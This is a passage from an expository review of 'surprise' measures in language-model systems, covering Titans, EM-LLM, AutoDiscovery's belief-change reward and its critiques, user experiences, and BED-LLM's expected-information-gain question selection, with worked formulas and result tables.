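Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss "momentary surprise". The memory updates its weights in two steps:

S_t = η S_(t−1) − θ × gradient

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

Here θ is the step size, not a hypothesis. The number η determines how much of the previous update carries over, so the memory also records what follows a surprising token, and α is a forgetting rate.

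Squared error stands in for surprisal here, as in the prediction-error rewards for exploring agents, so the gradient is in effect the slope of a surprisal rather than surprisal itself. It isn't Bayesian surprise either, because the memory, unlike VIME, has no posterior and no measure of its uncertainty.

The difference matters for noise. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is always 1, the step size is 0.1, and there is no forgetting or carry-over. If the value is always 1, the gradient starts at −2 and shrinks by a fifth with each repetition. If the value is randomly 1 or −1, the weight stays fairly close to 0 and the gradient typically stays about 2 in size, however long the noise continues. Titans can partly compensate because the model learns to set η, θ and α for each token, so it could learn to take small steps for the kinds of token that are usually noise.

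Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed standard models with the same context window and handled texts of more than 2 million tokens. They left some design choices unclear, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) set out to build an independent version and examine those choices.

Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, use surprise to divide a long text into episodes. Their system, EM-LLM, stores the episodes and retrieves relevant ones later. The paper's summary says that the system uses "Bayesian surprise", but the formula marks a possible boundary wherever

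−log p(token | preceding text) > μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent values and γ is a constant. The left side is ordinary surprisal, so the label doesn't fit. A random serial number in the middle of a story could start a new episode without changing anything the model believes about the story. A long run of random characters would cause less trouble, because it would soon raise μ and with it the threshold.

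EM-LLM then moves the boundaries so that each episode contains similar material. Across five language models, its average score on a set of long-text tasks was 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than that of InfLLM, a system that cuts text into blocks of fixed size. Fountas and colleagues also found that boundaries based on surprisal were closer than evenly spaced ones to the boundaries people marked in podcasts. They cite Kumar and colleagues' study of story listeners in support, but that study found that changes in the model's forecast predicted human boundaries and surprisal did not. EM-LLM might therefore do better with a measure of changing forecasts, which Fountas and colleagues did not test.

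The name fits better in *SPIKE-RL* (2025), which describes a system for finding the important moments in a video. A model writes several hypotheses about what is happening, in ordinary sentences, and scores how plausible each one is before and after a new frame. The frame's surprise is the relative entropy of the new beliefs with respect to the old ones. The model estimates plausibility directly instead of applying Bayes' theorem, so the new beliefs are not exact posteriors. But comparing beliefs about a few sentences is far easier than comparing beliefs about billions of weights.

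## Can a language model's changes of belief guide scientific search?

A language model's changes of belief can steer an automated search toward results that people also find unexpected. They can't show that those results are true or important, because a programming error or a chance pattern in the data can change the model's beliefs as much as a real discovery can.

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches in this way. Most automated research systems start from a person's question, but AutoDiscovery starts with only a dataset and its description, and has to choose which hypotheses to test. Earlier systems of this kind often chose hypotheses that a language model rated as interesting. Because human scientists disagree widely about what is interesting, Agarwal and colleagues wanted a more clearly defined criterion.

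### How AutoDiscovery works

For each hypothesis, AutoDiscovery goes through the following steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the dataset and a hypothesis that predicts the result, such as "banks refuse older mortgage applicants more often".
2. The system asks the model n separate times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
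3. Other copies of the model write Python code to test the hypothesis, run it, fix errors and summarize the result.
4. The system shows the model this result and asks the same question another n times.
5. The system converts the numbers of "true" answers, k₁ before the result and k₂ after it, into two beta distributions. These represent beliefs about θ, the probability that a test on the data would support the hypothesis.

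prior: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

6. The hypothesis scores 1 if the mean of the belief has crossed 0.5, and 0 if it hasn't.

Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the result and 9 times out of 10 after it. The prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 3/12 = 0.25. The posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 12/22 ≈ 0.55. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise.

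The scores determine where the system searches next. Each new hypothesis branches off from an earlier one, and the model that proposes it sees all the results along that branch. To choose a branch, the system calculates

priority = average score in the branch + C √(2 ln N / N_b)

where N is the number of visits to the parent, N_b is the number of visits to the branch, and C sets how much the system explores. Suppose C = 1, and one branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits and another 1 surprise in 5 visits. Their priorities are 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 and 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the system tries the second branch, which it knows less about. With C = 0 it would always take the branch with the best record.

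### How the score differs from Bayesian surprise

In the textbook definition, the observer calculates her posterior from the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis. AutoDiscovery instead treats the model's n answers after the result as new observations and pools them with its n answers from before. The evidence therefore always counts as the same number of observations as the prior, whether the experiment covered 80 people or 80,000.

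Agarwal and colleagues defended the pooling in a February 2026 update. GPT-4o's mean belief in the statement "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" was 0.96. After they gave it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones, the mean fell to 0.51, about what a model with no prior would give. Pooling the two sets of answers gave 0.74. Pooling is a reasonable correction when a model's new answers don't reflect its prior, but the result depends on the weight given to each set.

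The yes/no score also ignores the size of the change. The table shows three cases with ten answers before the result and ten after.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Relative entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 3.5 bits | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.2 bits | 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 5.6 bits | 0 |

The largest possible change of belief does not register as a surprise, because a model that switches from unanimously calling a hypothesis false to unanimously calling it true only brings the mean to 0.5, not past it. A model with no firm opinion can cross 0.5 by chance. With 30 answers before the result and 30 after, as in the main experiments, a model that always answered at random would register a "surprise" in about 35% of cases.

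The paper's vocabulary is also confusing, because it calls a crossing of 0.5 a "surprisal". The score has no direct connection to −log p(x).

The February update replaced the yes/no score with one that grows with the change in the mean. It also replaced "true" and "false" with five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and let the model decline to answer. These changes address the problems in the table but remove relative entropy from the reward. The current reward is closer to total variation than to Itti and Baldi's measure, because total variation is the change in probability when a statement is either true or false.

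### Results and the human study

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, testing up to 500 hypotheses on each. With GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a search that always followed the most successful branch worked just as well.

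This comparison shows only that the tree search is good at finding high scores, because all the methods used the same score. To find out whether the score means anything to people, the researchers recruited raters with a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical field. Three raters judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They used sliders to report how strongly they believed the hypothesis, how useful it would be to know the answer, and how interesting it was.

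The hypotheses came from searches with four rewards. In three of these searches, the system simply asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward | Surprising to raters | Interest rating | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
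| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The large gap in the first column is good evidence that measuring a model's beliefs before and after a result works better than asking it what would surprise it. The figure was similar, 62%, among the raters who knew the subject best. However, raters gave their belief only once for each hypothesis, so "surprising" seems to mean that the result contradicted what they expected, not that it changed their minds. The median rater also spent only about a minute on each hypothesis.

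The last two columns show that raters found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possible explanation is that surprising results are no more likely than others to be worth knowing.

### Surprises that earlier results already implied

A Bayesian observer uses each posterior as the prior for her next observation. AutoDiscovery instead elicited the model's prior for each hypothesis as if the model had seen none of the earlier results.

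Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that trees grow taller in wetter plots, and a test supports it. The system then tests the same claim for the northern plots alone. The model, with no record of the first test, again starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.8, which looks like a second discovery. With that record, it might have started at 0.7.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They counted a surprise whenever the mean belief moved by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the original method found 85 surprises on average. When the model first saw the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, the count fell by 32, or 37.5%. The researchers call the surprises that disappeared spurious.

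That figure is a net change, because showing the model earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Some of the new surprises may be real conflicts with earlier findings, and others may have appeared because an irrelevant finding misled the model.

In a small study, specialists judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 "surprising" hypotheses in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%), so these 21 hypotheses may not have been real surprises.

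The obvious remedy was to reward only surprises that remained after the model had seen the earlier results. This had no effect on how many such surprises the search found. The reward influences which branch the system extends, but the system then picked at random from a list of hypotheses already waiting there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picks:

- It discards a hypothesis if earlier results have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
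- From the rest, it takes the one least similar in meaning to those it has already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

In runs of 500 hypotheses, the new method found about 41 more of the corrected surprises than the original search, an increase of 30.62%. About half of that gain came from removing near-duplicates, which doesn't require a measure of surprise. Even with these changes, switching the reward from the old priors to the new ones still made little difference.

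The first rule could also discard some of the best experiments. If earlier findings have raised belief in a claim from 0.2 to 0.8, a test that then refutes it would be very informative. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that are worth revisiting when evidence is stronger or conflicting.

### Errors, chance and unstable beliefs

A bug in the code can reverse a result, and a model that treats the result as correct will change its beliefs anyway. The AutoDiscovery researchers checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that 98% had followed their plans faithfully. If the same rate held elsewhere, a run of 500 would include about 10 faulty experiments. A search for surprises would tend to pick these out, because faulty results are often unexpected.

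Chance has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a 5% probability, and the test detects a real effect 80% of the time but also reports one 5% of the time when there is none. After a positive result, the probability that the effect is real should be

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 46%

The same result would raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at 50% to 94%. Surprising results are therefore less reliable than expected ones from the same test, and need more confirmation. A careful observer would allow for both bugs and chance in her likelihoods, but AutoDiscovery leaves this to the model's judgment when the model answers "true" or "false".

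That judgment can fail in opposite ways. GPT-4o abandoned a strong prior when it saw evenly balanced evidence. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in a small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which kept its hypothesis in about a quarter of its failed investigations despite recognizing that the evidence conflicted with it. In other failed investigations, it misread or made up its experimental results. Yu and colleagues conclude, "Belief change alone is not necessarily progress." Stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes, but their stated beliefs can still depend on how the question is worded.

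In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared AutoDiscovery with other systems on 40 datasets. A language model graded each claim twice, once for how well the evidence supported it and once for how much it added to a basic analysis. Claims had to do well on both to count as high quality.

| System | Claims | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with no search method | 381 | 12.3% |
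| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 9.3% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 24.5% |

AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher than the plain agent's for added value but lower for evidence. StatefulDiscovery compares each hypothesis with alternatives and checks for errors before it accepts a claim, so it was designed for the qualities the graders measured. Each system could also run code only 40 times, which gives a tree search few chances to identify productive branches. Still, the comparison suggests that searching for surprises doesn't automatically produce better findings.

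### What users found

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop AutoDiscovery, tried it with students at the University of Washington in the spring of 2026. According to Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, 25 teams proposed projects and ten projects went ahead.

One group found signs that routine tests of a lithium battery's health may speed up its aging, but this was only a correlation, and a controlled experiment would have to confirm the effect. Another group was inserting light-sensitive segments into proteins, and AutoDiscovery suggested that the successful insertions were anchored at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a long-established principle of protein binding, so it was probably true but not very new.

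A third group gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. It produced about 15 promising leads from real reactor measurements. The students attributed the poor results to the simulated data, since the model's expectations come from the real world. Simulation can't be the whole explanation, though, because another group got a useful lead from six million simulated polymers.

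Ai2 says that a surprising result may not be important or hold up in further tests. The students had to check each result against the evidence and the published literature, and they found that they had to use more judgment with the tool than without it.

Such checks have supported at least one surprising finding. Researchers have long thought that invasive lobular breast cancer provokes little immune activity, but AutoDiscovery found more than expected. Ai2 (2026) reports that the team then found the same pattern in a separate group of patients and saw immune cells around the tumors in laboratory samples. This shows that the method can lead to a real finding, but not how often it does. Users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

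### Choosing the experiment beforehand

AutoDiscovery scores an experiment after running it. An experimenter could instead compare experiments by their expected information gain before running them. The two approaches favor different hypotheses.

Suppose a test always gives the right answer. If the observer's belief in a hypothesis is 50%, the test will yield 1 bit of Bayesian surprise whatever the result. If her belief is 5%, the test will yield 4.32 bits if the hypothesis is true but only 0.07 bits if it is false, an average of 0.29 bits. An experimenter who maximizes expected information gain would test the first hypothesis. An experimenter looking for large surprises would choose hypotheses like the second, but only one in 20 of them would be true if the observer's beliefs were well calibrated.

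Seeking large surprises therefore works best when the model's confidence is misplaced. AutoDiscovery returns to subjects the model has already been wrong about, because it may be wrong about them again. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' goal of extending the model's own knowledge.

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose questions by expected information gain. They tested it on 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. At each turn, their system lists candidates, such as famous people, and removes those that contradict earlier replies. It then proposes several questions and estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each candidate. These estimates are likelihoods, so the system can calculate H(X) − H(X|Θ) for each question before asking it.

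Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation for a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

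The question about metal is a small example of the noisy television problem. A system that favored questions with the least predictable replies would rate it almost as highly as the question about Europe.

The next table gives the success rates of GPT-4o with 100 targets in each category.

| How the system chooses questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks | 45% | 45% | 34% |
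| Least predictable reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Expected information gain, without removing contradictions | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across all the models tested, choosing questions by expected information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking. Choosing the question with the least predictable reply did almost as well for animals, probably because most questions about animals have clear answers. It gave no improvement over simply asking in a second task, where the system had to learn a person's taste in films and the answers are less clear.

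The last row of the table is further evidence that a model's raw beliefs are unreliable. Without the filter, the model kept suggesting answers that earlier replies had ruled out, and became confident too soon. Even a sound rule for choosing questions then did worse than using no rule in two of the three categories.

Expected information gain also requires more preparation than AutoDiscovery's score. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains that it depends on an explicit model of how each experiment could turn out. Building one is manageable when the reply is "yes" or "no", but much harder for an open-ended analysis of a new dataset. The calculation also cannot include the value of revealing something that none of the listed hypotheses allows.

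*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) deals with part of this problem by revising its list of hypotheses after each round and choosing experiments that would distinguish between them. It recovered hidden scientific laws more often than earlier methods, with fewer experiments. The experiments were simulated, though, so they did not include the equipment failures and costs of a real laboratory.
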